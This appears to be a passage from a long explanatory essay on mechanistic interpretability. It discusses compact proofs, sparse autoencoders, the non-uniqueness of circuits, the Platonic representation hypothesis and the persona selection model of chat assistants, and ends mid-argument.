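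To prove a guarantee, they built an idealised network that follows an explanation exactly, and calculated how far the real network's scores could be from the ideal ones. If the correct answer leads by 5 in the ideal network and the difference can reduce that lead by at most 3, the real network must also be right. If the difference could reduce the lead by 8, the proof can't count that input as correct, even if the real network gets it right. They say the ideal network treats all 14,400 pairs of shuffles alike, so they had to check it on only one pair.

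| | Trying every input | Coset account | Wu and colleagues' account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average guaranteed accuracy | 100% | 0% | 50.4% |
| Networks with a guarantee of at least 95% | All | None | 45% |

Wu and colleagues' account gave an average guarantee of 50.4 per cent, but this average is misleading because hardly any network was near it. The guarantee was near 100 per cent for roughly half the networks and 0 per cent for most of the rest. Computing it took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.20 seconds for trying every input. The difference is modest but would grow for larger groups.

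A guarantee of 0 per cent doesn't show that an explanation is false. All 100 networks had the cosets that Stander and colleagues described. But the coset account doesn't specify several things, such as the exact output weights, and the proof had to assume the worst case for each. Wu and colleagues, who wrote the proof, acknowledge that some of their assumptions may have been harsher than necessary. A supporter of the coset account could still find a better proof.

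When Wu and colleagues examined the networks for which their own account gave no good guarantee, they found that many did work differently from that account. Some lacked neurons for certain pairs of points, and others measured different pairs in different directions. Experiments that altered the network had been a less demanding test. Wu and colleagues repeated Stander and colleagues' interventions on a network that they knew could not work as the coset account describes, and the results pointed the same way as before. Those interventions could have counted against the coset account, but their results supported it only weakly.

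A strong guarantee is better evidence, as long as the proof is also shorter than trying every input, which can be done without explaining the network. The guarantee shows that the real network is close to the ideal one, but it doesn't rule out another equally short description of the same network. This problem also arises in larger models.

These results also weaken McCracken and colleagues' claim to have unified addition and shuffling. They argued that networks use cosets or approximate cosets for both tasks, relying on Stander and colleagues for the shuffling case. Networks do have cosets in both cases, but for shuffling, cosets alone did not guarantee any accuracy. McCracken and colleagues conjecture that their account extends to other groups, but they did not test the many groups between these two extremes.

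### Obstacles in larger models

Gross et al. and Wu et al. both studied single-layer networks. Wu et al. also describe work by Yip and others, who used an explanation of modular addition to bound a network's error, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi cite another application of compact proofs from 2025. Extending the method to a language model would be much harder, because there is usually no complete list of inputs and many inputs have no agreed correct answer. Researchers would first have to define what they want to prove.

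The errors in an explanation also add up. If an explanation is off by 1 in each of 100 places and the errors are independent, they mostly cancel and typically add up to about 10. But a proof has to allow for 100 unless it shows why they cancel. Even in one-layer networks, when Gross and colleagues simplified four matrices separately, the combined error was small in practice, but the worst case was so large that the guarantee became useless. They suspect that there is often no short explanation for why such errors cancel. If so, an explanation could be both simple and nearly right without leading to a compact proof. They suggest replacing strict guarantees with estimates of what typically happens, which would be easier to obtain but could be wrong.

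## Whether the shortest account of a language model's internals is the true one

Researchers can't yet turn explanations of language models into useful proofs, so they need other ways to decide which explanations to believe. Much of their work relies on a simple picture in which a model stores its features in superposition as directions in activation space and combines a few of them in a small circuit for each task.

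If this is right, a dictionary of features and some short wiring diagrams could describe a model with billions of weights. The picture would also unify facts that otherwise seem unrelated. For example, single neurons often respond to several unrelated concepts, which we should expect if many feature directions overlap, and researchers can change what a model writes about by adding a direction to its activity.

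### Features as directions

The case for superposition is strongest for tokens, because a language model usually has to distinguish many more of them than its activity space has dimensions. The claim about concepts is bolder. It holds that a model's activity x, for any input, is a sum of feature directions:

x = a₁f₁ + a₂f₂ + … + aₘfₘ

There are many more features (m) than dimensions, but nearly all the strengths a are zero for any one input.

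*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) adopts three conditions from Jacqueline Harding for saying that a pattern of activity represents something. For a direction to represent French, the activity along it must carry information about whether the text is French. The model must also use this information, so removing it should make the model worse at French. Finally, it must be possible for the direction to misrepresent the text, so adding it should make the model treat an English text as French. Meeting all three conditions is good evidence for one feature, but it doesn't show that the model's whole activity is a sparse sum of such features.

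The networks that learned modular addition don't fit the simplest version of the theory. They represent numbers as points on circles, and a point on a circle takes two coordinates, so no single direction stands for a number. Researchers can account for this by allowing a feature to occupy a small subspace instead of a line, but the theory then rules out less.

### How a sparse autoencoder chooses

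Nobody can list a language model's features in advance, so researchers search for them with a sparse autoencoder (SAE). This is a small extra network that converts the model's activity x into a much longer list of strengths z, often 16 to 64 times as long, and then rebuilds x from it:

x̂ = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ

The directions d are the SAE's guesses at the model's features. Training adjusts them to lower this loss, averaged over a large amount of text:

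loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (|z₁| + |z₂| + … + |zₘ|)

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second penalizes the total strength of the active features, with weight λ.

If three features lie in a plane, with directions 120 degrees apart, and the activity is one unit along the first, then strengths of 1, 0 and 0 rebuild it exactly. The three directions add up to zero, so strengths of 2, 1 and 1 also rebuild it exactly. The first term of the loss is the same for both accounts. The second term is λ for the one-feature account and 4λ for the three-feature account, so the SAE represents the activity with a single active feature. If the input really contained all three features, at strengths 2, 1 and 1, that representation would be wrong.

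The preference for few features is therefore an assumption researchers make about the model before they look at it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi acknowledge this and add that some popular types of SAE also assume that a feature is rarely both weak and important.

Sparsity can also favour unhelpful detail. Suppose a larger SAE replaces a single feature for French with one for French about football and another for French about cooking. Each French text still activates only one feature, so the number of active features stays the same. But if the two topics are equally common, recording which feature is active takes an extra bit. An SAE that minimises description length would split the feature only if the reconstruction improved enough to offset that bit. Ayonrinde and Jaburi report that using description length avoids unwanted splitting, gives a principled way to choose the number of features, and makes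 the resulting explanation unique. But even a unique explanation may describe features that the model doesn't use.

### What makes an explanation good

Ayonrinde and Jaburi developed their framework partly because of the conflicting accounts of how networks combine shuffles. They call a property a "virtue" only if it indicates truth, not if researchers merely value it. Their three measures of simplicity are the counts and lengths described earlier. An SAE's sparsity belongs with the counts of entities.

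They define the unification of an explanation E as the expected value of:

log [P(all the observations given E) / product of P(each observation given E)]

In the ten-bin example, the unifying theory gives the observed pair a probability of 0.1, while the separate probabilities multiply to 0.01, so the theory scores log₂ 10, or 3.3 bits. The rival theory scores 0. This score is close to Myrvold's measure, but it leaves out his comparison with how informative the facts are about each other without the theory. If everyone already knew that A's bin determined B's, every sensible theory would score 3.3 bits, so the score would not favour any of them.

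Fruitfulness is the probability an explanation gives to data that were not available when it was proposed. For example, researchers who find a French direction in news reports can measure its fruitfulness by testing it on love letters. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also count an explanation as fruitful if it helps with practical tasks, such as making a model forget something.

The physicist David Deutsch argues that a good explanation is hard to vary. In one formal version of this idea, an explanation is hard to vary if no small edit would improve its log-likelihood minus its complexity. This test penalises arbitrary additions, much as MacKay's calculation does. However, it compares an explanation only with its close neighbours, so two very different explanations can both pass.

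Ayonrinde and Jaburi rely mostly on other philosophers, including Richard Swinburne, to show that simplicity indicates truth, and they refer readers to a 2018 book by Samuel Schindler for a detailed defence. That defence concerns scientific theories in general, so even if it succeeds, someone who applies it to one language model still needs a reason to think that training produces sparse internals.

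Ayonrinde and Jaburi rate two current methods, SAEs and circuits, low on unification, because researchers usually explain one behaviour at a time and seldom ask how the explanations fit together. Induction heads, which are attention components that help a model continue a repeated sequence, are an exception because models seem to reuse them in many tasks. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also warn that some SAE features hardly affect the model's output, which makes the strengths of those features "effectively free parameters".

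### Features in networks that have learned nothing

An SAE's features often look meaningful. Early work on small models found features for DNA sequences and legal language, and researchers have since trained SAEs on large commercial models. How much this shows depends on what an SAE would find in a network with nothing to discover.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights and on copies of these models with random weights. For each SAE, they sampled 100 features and had a language model describe each one from texts that activated it. The language model then used the description to judge whether the words marked in other texts were the ones that activated the feature.

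In the largest model, the scores for the trained and randomised networks overlapped. As a control, Heap and colleagues replaced each word's input to the trained model with fresh noise every time the word occurred, and the scores fell almost to chance. High scores are therefore evidence that the SAE found some regularity, but hardly any evidence that the model learned it.

The regularity may come from the text itself. A rare word such as "serendipitous" produces a distinctive pattern even in a random network, an SAE can isolate that pattern, and a language model can easily describe it. Heap and colleagues supported this explanation by measuring the entropy of each feature's activity across tokens, which is higher when the activity is spread more widely. A feature that responds equally to eight tokens has an entropy of 3 bits, and one that responds to a single token has 0. In the trained models,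 entropy rose in later layers, as expected if those layers represent more abstract concepts, but in the randomised models it tended to stay low.

So trained networks contain something extra that the usual score misses. The score also separated trained from random networks better when the models were small. Heap and colleagues cite a study of chess-playing networks in which SAEs found much more meaningful structure in trained networks than in random ones.

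In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) ran a more direct test, using artificial activity built so that the superposition theory was true of it. The activity had 100 dimensions and 3,200 known features, of which about 20 were active at a time. They then trained four types of SAE on it, each set to the correct number of features and sparsity.

When all the features were equally common, one type of SAE recovered 99.9 per cent of them. The other three recovered almost none, although they explained at least two thirds of the variance in the activity. When some features were much rarer than others, as in real text, the best type recovered 43 per cent of the features and the others 7 to 9 per cent. Yet all four were about equally sparse and each explained about 71 per cent of the variance, so a researcher with a real model, who can't look up the true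 features, would have had no grounds for choosing the best one.

This failure is evidence against the method but not against the superposition theory, because the theory held in every experiment. Korznikov and colleagues then turned to real models, mainly Google's Gemma-2-2B, and compared ordinary SAEs with versions that had some parts fixed at random values or kept close to them.

| Test | Fully trained SAEs | Partly random SAEs |
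|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Quality of feature descriptions | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Detecting a concept from a few features | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Editing the model's activity precisely | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The scores are close enough to show that these tests can't validate a set of features, but they don't show that trained SAEs learn nothing. One of the baselines let each direction move from its random starting point as long as its cosine similarity with that point stayed at or above 0.8. The activity has 2,304 dimensions, so a random direction typically has a similarity of only about 0.02 with any given feature, but moving within this limit could raise that to about 0.6. This baseline may therefore have learned a good deal.

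Researchers may not need SAE features to get compact circuits. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) argues that circuits made of a model's ordinary neurons are already sparse. According to *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026), they are as sparse as circuits made of SAE features. If so, compactness is no reason to prefer SAE features. However, the second paper found that feature circuits in Gemma-2-2B varied less than neuron circuits between examples of the same task, an advantage that held on five of six tasks. Circuits made of whole attention heads and layers varied much less than either.

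### Forty-five thousand explanations of one small network

Even when researchers know every component of a network, they may find too many explanations. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network had only two hidden layers of three neurons each, so they could try every possible circuit.

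The researchers found 85 circuits that gave the right answer to every input with the rest of the network removed. On average, they found about 536 ways to label each circuit's neurons as logic gates, for a total of 45,543 interpretations. They also worked in the other direction, starting with two algorithms for XOR and checking where each could fit in the network. Both fitted perfectly, in 159 ways altogether, even when the researchers intervened on the neurons.

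Two accounts of a network can be equally short and correct for every input, yet disagree about what its neurons compute. Suppose one neuron's activity is 0, 1, 1 and 2 for the inputs 00, 01, 10 and 11, and another's is 2, 1, 1 and 0. The network answers yes unless either neuron reaches 2. If we count a neuron as on when its activity is above 0.5, the first computes "at least one" and the second "not both", and the network answers yes when both are on. If we use a threshold of 1.5 instead, the first computes "both" and the second "neither", and the network answers yes when both are off.

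An intervention distinguishes the two accounts. We run the network on 01 but set the first neuron to 2, its value for 11. Under the first account, both neurons are still on, so it predicts yes. Under the second, only one neuron is on, so it predicts no, which matches the network's output. Some of the 45,543 interpretations might fail this kind of test, because Méloux and colleagues required them only to be consistent with the network's ordinary activity. The 159, however, had passed intervention tests, and they came from only two candidate algorithms.

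Deleting the rest of the network shows that a circuit can do the task alone. Two circuits that pass this test may both run in the intact network, one as a backup, so they don't always represent conflicting explanations. Spare capacity seems to allow more interpretations. When Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. The number fell when they trained a network on up to four logic gates at once. A language model has far more to learn than four logic gates, so it may have less room for alternatives, but they also found 3,209 working circuits in just the last layers of a larger network that recognised handwritten digits.

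They considered preferring the sparsest circuit but rejected this solution. Sparsity could not single out one explanation in their experiments, and they saw little reason to dismiss a quite different account only because it had one extra component.

### Several circuits in the same language model

Researchers usually report one circuit for each task a language model performs. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) points out that the standard procedure averages each component's importance over all the examples, so it returns a single circuit even if the model handles different examples in different ways.

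*All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) calls a model's circuits non-unique if two different ones each preserve nearly all of its performance on a task. It measures their overlap as the number of shared connections divided by the number that appear in either circuit. Two circuits of 100 connections that share 20 have an overlap of 20/180, or about 11 per cent.

*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) looked for alternatives within small groups of neurons. The interpretability company Goodfire had changed a language model's answer to a riddle about *The Lion King* from "Scar" to "Simba" by removing 18 neurons. Yavuz wrote similar two-step questions for three smaller models and chose 12 neurons for each question. Copying these neurons' activity from the first step alone ("Who is the main character?") made the model prefer the intermediate answer in 28 of 32 cases, while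 copying the activity of random neurons never did.

Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of each group. In 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no neuron in common could each change the model's preferred answer. This happened in 13 of the 15 cases where the model was unsure and in 4 of the 13 where it was more confident.

Simple addition could explain much of this pattern. Suppose the right answer leads by 4 and each of the 12 neurons can reduce the lead by 1.1. Any four neurons are enough to change the answer, so the group contains three separate sets that work. If the lead is 8, changing the answer takes eight neurons, and a group of 12 can't contain two separate sets of that size. The effects in Yavuz's experiments were roughly additive. If all 12 neurons reduce the lead, the smallest set that changes the answer is the shortest explanation of the change, but it can leave out most of the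 neurons that contribute.

Another of Yavuz's experiments shows how a convincing group of neurons can mislead. Setting 12 neurons to zero cut a model's lead for the right capital city by 27 per cent, while zeroing random neurons had almost no effect. But replacing the 12 neurons' values with their values from questions about other capitals changed nothing. Their activity was nearly constant, so they showed no sign of holding information about the particular city.

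### One mechanism or many

Different circuits can implement the same mechanism. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models, all for continuing a repeated sequence of tokens. They varied only how common the tokens were, with three circuits for each model and condition. The circuits looked specialised, and those for rare tokens were larger.

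When Makou and colleagues tested each circuit on the other kinds of token, the apparent specialisation disappeared. Connections found only with rare tokens also helped with common ones. In every model except the smallest, the connections that most conditions shared recovered at least 99 per cent of the circuits' performance. The researchers could also swap internal activity between conditions without harm. As a check, they trained small networks to use two different rules, and their tests detected the difference. The tests could still have missed advantages below roughly 1 to 3 percentage points.

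They also found that a common way of testing circuits is too lenient, because it keeps every connection that leaves a selected component, including those the circuit omits. This made circuits look up to 85 percentage points more accurate than they were with only their own connections. A researcher can thus report a compact circuit after testing a much larger one.

Two months later, Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, tested whether two competent analysts would describe the same model to a regulator in the same way, and reached a less reassuring conclusion. The model was GPT-2 small, and the task was to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to". Mahale tried 15,840 combinations of published settings, of which 7,561 produced a circuit, and used a fixed rule to turn each circuit into a statement about the model.

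The most common statement, at 41 per cent, was that the behaviour came mainly from early layers. The next, at 28 per cent, was that it came from late layers. The median overlap between two circuits was 4 per cent. Part of this disagreement arises because the circuits ranged from 10 to 10,000 connections. A circuit of 10 that lies entirely inside one of 10,000 overlaps it by only 0.1 per cent. When Mahale compared circuits of equal size and considered only which layers they pointed to, 27 per cent of pairs still disagreed, compared with 38 per cent for random circuits.

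Mahale also answered Makou and colleagues directly. Interchangeable circuits should succeed and fail on the same examples. Pairs of circuits agreed on 60 per cent of examples, but two circuits that were each independently right 72 per cent of the time would agree about as often. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.015.

Mahale's result challenges the idea that circuit discovery always finds versions of one mechanism, but it doesn't overturn the earlier result from Makou and colleagues. They kept the method fixed and changed the input, whereas Mahale changed the method, including how to disable the rest of the model. Disabling it differently could make even the same circuit fail on different examples. A third of Mahale's circuits had only 10 connections, and circuits of that size were right about half the time, so they may contain little of any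 mechanism. The comparison also makes sense only if both circuits in a pair answered the same prompts, but the study's random seeds selected different prompts, and Mahale doesn't explain how the calculation dealt with this.

To settle more of the disagreement, researchers could take accurate circuits of equal size from Mahale's grid and test them all on the same prompts, disabling the rest of the model in the same way each time. They could then swap activity between the circuits. Until that is done, a discovered circuit is reasonable evidence that its components matter, but weak evidence that they are the whole mechanism.

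### Whether to keep looking for full accounts

Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott argued in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025) that complex systems are generally hard to describe compactly, and that a terabyte-sized model may not reduce to anything a person can understand.

They are surely right about some of what a model contains. If a model can recite thousands of unrelated birth dates, an account must include those dates to reproduce its answers. But a short account could still explain how the model looks up a date, just as we can explain how a telephone directory works without listing the numbers. Their argument gives complete short accounts a low prior probability, but it is weaker against a short account of one mechanism, and successful predictions can outweigh a low prior.

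Ayonrinde and Jaburi state the opposing, more hopeful view as a conjecture, the principle of explanatory optimism. The strong form is that people, given enough time and good tools, could understand everything that matters to the behaviour of an intelligent system within some class of complexity. The weak form is that they could understand most of it. The conjecture fails if models rely heavily on alien concepts, which no explanation could make intelligible to people. Ayonrinde and Jaburi think interpretability needs at least the weak form to be true, but they don't argue that it is, and they leave the class of complexity for others to define.

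Explanatory optimism also differs from a belief in short explanations. As they note, compressing a file does not obviously make it easier to understand. The shortest exact description of a model might be a compressed copy of its weights, while an account that people could follow might be longer, less exact, or both. How much error is acceptable depends on what the account is for. Someone who wants to steer a model can tolerate more error than someone who wants a safety guarantee.

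Google DeepMind's interpretability team, led by Neel Nanda, moved towards practical tests in 2025. The team had tried to use SAEs to detect harmful intent in users' requests, and found that a linear probe, a single direction fitted to labelled examples, worked better. It cut back its research on SAEs and later gave up full reverse-engineering as its main aim. The result counts against SAEs as a tool, but it mildly supports linear features, because the probe also reads a concept from one direction.

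Non-uniqueness is less of a problem if explanations are judged by practical tests. Méloux and colleagues describe a pragmatic position, which they trace partly to van Fraassen, that it doesn't matter if several explanations fit as long as they help people predict or control the model. Their example is a dispute over a method for locating algorithms in networks. Critics argued that the method's interventions could activate normally inactive pathways and so misrepresent the mechanism. Defenders replied, among other things, that the resulting explanations still let people predict and manipulate the network.

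That reply is adequate while the kind of data stays the same. A probe for harmful intent that had learned to recognise a style of writing would pass the same tests as one that recognised the intent, until users changed their style. DeepMind's approach therefore still needs tests on new kinds of data, where the true account and a convenient one make different predictions.

People who want full accounts need such tests even more, because they claim to know the mechanism. Ayonrinde and Jaburi require the steps of an explanation to match the model's activity layer by layer, not just its outputs. Méloux and colleagues suggest also requiring a causal reason for leaving out any component. Both demands are likely to make explanations longer. Researchers who meet them could then publish their account of one behaviour, along with the result that the best rival account predicts, before anyone runs the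 intervention that would decide between the two.

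## Whether large models converge on one representation

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that as neural networks become more capable, their representations grow more alike and approach one shared statistical model of the world. They expect this whatever the architecture, and whether a network learns from images or text. The name refers to Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of real things. In the hypothesis, images and text are the shadows, and the shared representation describes the things that cast them.

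The hypothesis would unify several earlier findings by explaining them all as results of models recovering the same structure. Researchers had joined the early layers of one image network to the later layers of another through a simple trained layer, and the combined network still worked well. Others had connected an image model to a language model with a single linear map, and the pair could answer questions about pictures. Language models trained only on text arrange colours roughly as people perceive them.

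### Why models might converge

Huh and colleagues give three reasons to expect large models to converge. Training on more tasks leaves fewer possible representations, because a representation has to work well enough for every task. If there is a best representation, larger models are more likely to get close to it. Training also favours simple functions, and the researchers think this bias grows with model size, which would push large models towards the same simple solution.

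These reasons suggest that the range of possible representations narrows, but not that only one remains. The appeal to simplicity is especially weak, because two networks can produce the same image of a skull with very different internal organisation.

They also prove that convergence would happen in an idealised world. Suppose each model learns which observations tend to occur together, and represents their similarity as:

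similarity(a, b) = log [P(a and b) / (P(a) × P(b))] + constant

If rain and umbrellas each appear in 10 per cent of scenes and appear together in 4 per cent, they occur together four times as often as they would by chance. Their similarity is then log 4 plus a constant, whether a model sees pictures of the scenes or reads about them. But the proof requires each event to have exactly one picture and one description. Real captions violate this, since "a dog on a beach" fits many photographs. Huh and colleagues acknowledge that missing information may limit how similar the representations can become.

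### Comparing neighbours and comparing layouts

Researchers compare two models by giving both the same items and checking which items each model represents as similar. They can't compare the models' activity directly because the models may have different numbers of dimensions. For example, if a vision model processes five photographs, a language model processes their captions, and each places the items along a line, researchers can check whether the same items are close together on both lines.

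| Item | Position, vision model | Position, language model | Two nearest, vision | Two nearest, language | Shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 0 | 0 | dog, horse | dog, horse | 2 |
| Dog | 1 | 1 | cat, horse | cat, horse | 2 |
| Horse | 3 | 5 | dog, cat | lorry, car | 0 |
| Car | 7 | 8 | lorry, horse | lorry, horse | 2 |
| Lorry | 9 | 7 | car, horse | car, horse | 2 |

The models share 8 of 10 neighbours, so their nearest-neighbour overlap is 0.8. Chance alone would give 0.5, because two random pairs drawn from the same four items share one item on average.

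This measure is local because it considers only each item's neighbours. Centred kernel alignment (CKA) is a global measure. To calculate it, we list the similarities between all pairs of items in each model, subtract the averages, and measure how closely the two lists match, on a scale from 0 to 1. For points on a line, CKA equals the squared correlation between the positions, which is 0.85 here. If the vision model placed the car and the lorry 100 units further from the animals, every item would keep its neighbours, so the overlap would still be 0.8, but CKA would fall to 0.73.

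Huh and colleagues compared vision models with language models by counting how many of an item's ten nearest neighbours they shared, using 1,024 Wikipedia images and their captions. Better language models shared more neighbours with vision models. Among 78 vision models, those that did well on more tasks also resembled one another more. But the overlap between vision and language models reached only 0.16, or 1.6 shared neighbours out of 10, where chance would give 0.1 shared neighbours. They leave open whether this is a strong or a weak match.

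They had tried CKA first and found only "a very weak trend". They had a reason to switch measures, because CKA also depends on comparisons that may not matter, such as how similar an orange is to Bill Gates. Still, they chose the new measure after seeing some of the results.

### Shuffling the captions

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) showed in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that larger models can score higher on measures of representational similarity even when their representations are unrelated.

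One cause is width. If two models have so many dimensions that each places all 1,024 items at right angles to one another, every item is equally unlike every other. The two lists of similarities are then identical and CKA is 1, even if every picture is paired with the wrong caption. Real models are less extreme, but the effect is still large. *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula for the average CKA that two models have by chance. It is 0.10 when each model spreads 1,024 items over 100 effective dimensions, and 0.29 with 300. The chance level of the neighbour overlap stays at about 0.01 whatever the width.

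The other cause is depth. Nobody knows in advance which layers of two models should match, so researchers usually compare every layer of one with every layer of the other and report the best score. Two models with 10 layers each give 100 comparisons, and two with 30 layers give 900. If the chance scores were independent, with an average of 0.10 and a standard deviation of 0.01, the best would typically be about 0.125 for the 10-layer models and 0.132 for the 30-layer models. Neighbouring layers resemble each other, so the real inflation is smaller, but it is still greater for deeper models.

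To measure both effects together, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions so that each picture had a random one, and again recorded the best score over all layers. They repeated this many times and took as a threshold the level that only about 5 per cent of the scores exceeded. This null baseline gives:

calibrated score = (score − threshold) / (1 − threshold)

Scores below the threshold count as 0. Suppose a small model scores 0.40 with a threshold of 0.25, and a larger one scores 0.50 with a threshold of 0.40. Their calibrated scores are 0.20 and 0.17, so the larger model's advantage disappears.

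Gröger and colleagues applied this calibration to 204 pairs of vision and language models, using the same 1,024 items. The correlation between CKA and the language models' ability was 0.86 before calibration and 0.45 afterwards. The correlations for other global measures also weakened, but the one for neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. Even among close neighbours, the models' representations matched in which items were near each other but not in how near they were.

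Gröger and colleagues therefore proposed that models converge only on local neighbourhoods, and named this the Aristotelian representation hypothesis after Plato's student. Models that agree on every distance also agree on every neighbour, so the original hypothesis implies the new one, but not the other way round. They call their version a refinement because they found little evidence of global convergence but did not rule it out.

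Shi and colleagues argue that the calibration may have removed a real trend. The layers with the highest chance scores tend to set the threshold, and these may not be the layers that match best. As models grow, the threshold can rise faster than the best match improves. In Meta's LLaMA-1 family, calibration turned a trend of 0.68 into one of −0.85. When Shi and colleagues compared fixed layers instead, either halfway through the models or at the end, calibration did not change the trend's direction. They conclude that global convergence remains an open question.

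### Relations and distances

Apart from the difference in scale, neighbour overlap depends only on which items are related, while CKA also depends on how similar they are. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) separates these two differences by adding a global measure that ignores distances. It connects all the items in each model with the shortest possible set of links, called a minimum spanning tree, and counts the links that both models share. In the example above, the vision model links the horse to the car and the language model links it to the lorry, but the other three links are the same.

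In the same 204 pairs, better models tended to share more of these links, even after calibration. You et al. then gave less credit for a shared link or neighbour if its distance differed between the models. In one version, a 10 per cent difference cut the credit to about 0.39. This reduced the average score to 39 per cent of its original value for neighbours and 35 per cent for trees. The rule could only lower scores, so the drop is less informative than the fact that better models lost much of their advantage as the rule became stricter, for both neighbours and trees. You et al. conclude that models converge on relations, both local and global, much more than on distances.

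The evidence for shared global relations is weaker than it appears. Shi and colleagues point out that a minimum spanning tree always includes the link from each item to its nearest neighbour. These made up about 88 per cent of the links shared by the vision and language models they studied, so the tree measure mostly repeats the local one. The models shared more of the remaining links than chance predicts, but Shi and colleagues could not establish that this number grows with model size.

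There is some theoretical reason to expect relations to converge more than distances. Shi and colleagues prove, for a simplified kind of learner, that two different training objectives can produce the same ranking of distances even though the distances themselves differ. The idealised learners in the original hypothesis agreed on distances too, but they all learned the same formula for similarity.

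### How close the neighbours are

The local hypothesis also has problems. An item's ten nearest neighbours out of 1,024 are the nearest 1 per cent, and in such a small collection they may not be very similar to it. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) added more items, so that the ten nearest were much closer. For a photograph of a car, a vision model might then find another car in the same pose, while a language model finds a caption about the same make. The overlap between the vision and language models' neighbours fell from 0.135 with 1,024 items to 0.008 with 15 million.

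Shi and colleagues attribute at least part of this fall to larger collections requiring finer comparisons. But two vision models or two language models still had overlaps of 0.35 to 0.62 in the larger collections, so the close neighbours were not just noise. When Koepke and colleagues compared the nearest 1 per cent instead of the nearest ten, the overlap between vision and language models remained stable. Vision and language models therefore seem to group items into similar broad categories but arrange the items within them differently.

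Huh and colleagues found that more detailed captions improved the match between vision and language models, as we should expect if missing information limited the match. Koepke and colleagues found that this improvement stopped at 100 to 250 words. With long captions, CKA between vision and language models reached 83 to 92 per cent of its level between two vision models, but a measure that compares the order of all the distances reached only 51 to 58 per cent. CKA depends mostly on a few broad distinctions, so it can be high even when the finer arrangement differs.

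They also tested whether the original trend extended to 55 language models, many of them newer than those in the 2024 study. Newer models that scored higher on reasoning and knowledge tests resembled vision models less than the trend predicted. The trend partly continued on two measures of language ability from the original study. However, the vision models stayed the same, which may have limited how far the match could improve.

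### What a shared structure represents

*The Concept of Representation in ML* (Landau and Keren, 2026) argues that even a perfect match between models would not show that they represent reality. The argument draws on a problem raised by the philosopher Jerry Fodor. Suppose dogs activate a model's internal state, but so do horses in poor light. The state might represent dogs and sometimes be mistaken, or it might represent "dogs or horses in poor light" and always be right. Correlations between the state and what activates it can't determine which interpretation is correct. Comparing two models doesn't help either, because models that respond to the same horses in the same way match perfectly under both.

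Some philosophers answer Fodor by saying that a state's content depends on its function in guiding successful behaviour. Landau and Keren favour Nicholas Shea's version, in which a system can acquire such functions through learning, without biological evolution. To learn what a pattern of activity represents, researchers would then have to find out how later parts of the model use it, as some interpretability experiments do by altering the pattern.

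This objection applies to the claim that models are recovering the structure of reality. Huh and colleagues could claim only that models share a statistical model of their data, but they would still need to define sharing. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) points out that if any linear map between two representations counts as a match, matching them on a limited set of items can be nearly trivial. If all distances have to agree, models with different widths and training objectives generally can't match.

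### What the narrower claim unifies

The strong version of the hypothesis has lost much of its support. The evidence still supports a narrower claim, that models agree on which items are neighbours, at least at the level of broad categories. This claim still connects facts about images and text. In the collection of 1,024 items, learning that one caption is among another's ten nearest raises the probability that the same is true of their pictures from about 1 per cent to 13.5 per cent.

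On Myrvold's account, this link supports a theory of convergence only to the extent that we wouldn't expect it otherwise. We should expect some agreement between any two competent models even if they are not approaching a common endpoint, because similar captions usually describe similar pictures and both kinds of model learn from overlapping internet data. The fact that agreement increases as models become more capable is better evidence for convergence, so it matters whether that trend continues in newer models.

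The narrower claim also explains less. It helps explain why people can roughly match pictures to captions using models trained separately on each, but not why a single linear map can connect an image model to a language model. Bending a line of points slightly into an arc keeps each point's neighbours the same, but no linear map can turn the line into the arc. Huh and colleagues also expected that training on images would improve language models, and that larger models would make fewer false statements. They derived both predictions from the idea that models approach an accurate picture of one world, and agreement about neighbours gives much less reason to expect either. Gröger and colleagues say the key open question is still why models converge on neighbourhoods but not on the overall layout, so their hypothesis describes a pattern without yet giving its cause.

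## Whether the concept of a character gives knowledge of language-model behaviour

A theory can organise facts about language models without mathematics. One such theory explains much of what chat models do with the everyday idea that the model is playing a character.

Developers build a chat model in two stages. In pre-training, a network learns to predict the next token in a huge collection of text. In post-training, the developers adjust its weights so that it answers users helpfully. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) point out that predicting a novel or a quarrel on a forum requires modelling the people in it. They think pre-training therefore teaches a network to imitate many characters, or personas, and post-training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. They wrote for Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and credit the idea to several earlier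 writers.

One account describes post-training as a kind of Bayesian updating. The pre-trained network in effect assigns probabilities to different characters the Assistant might have. Each training example raises the probability of characters who would respond that way and lowers the probability of those who wouldn't. On this account, we should predict what the finished model will do by asking what the Assistant would do.

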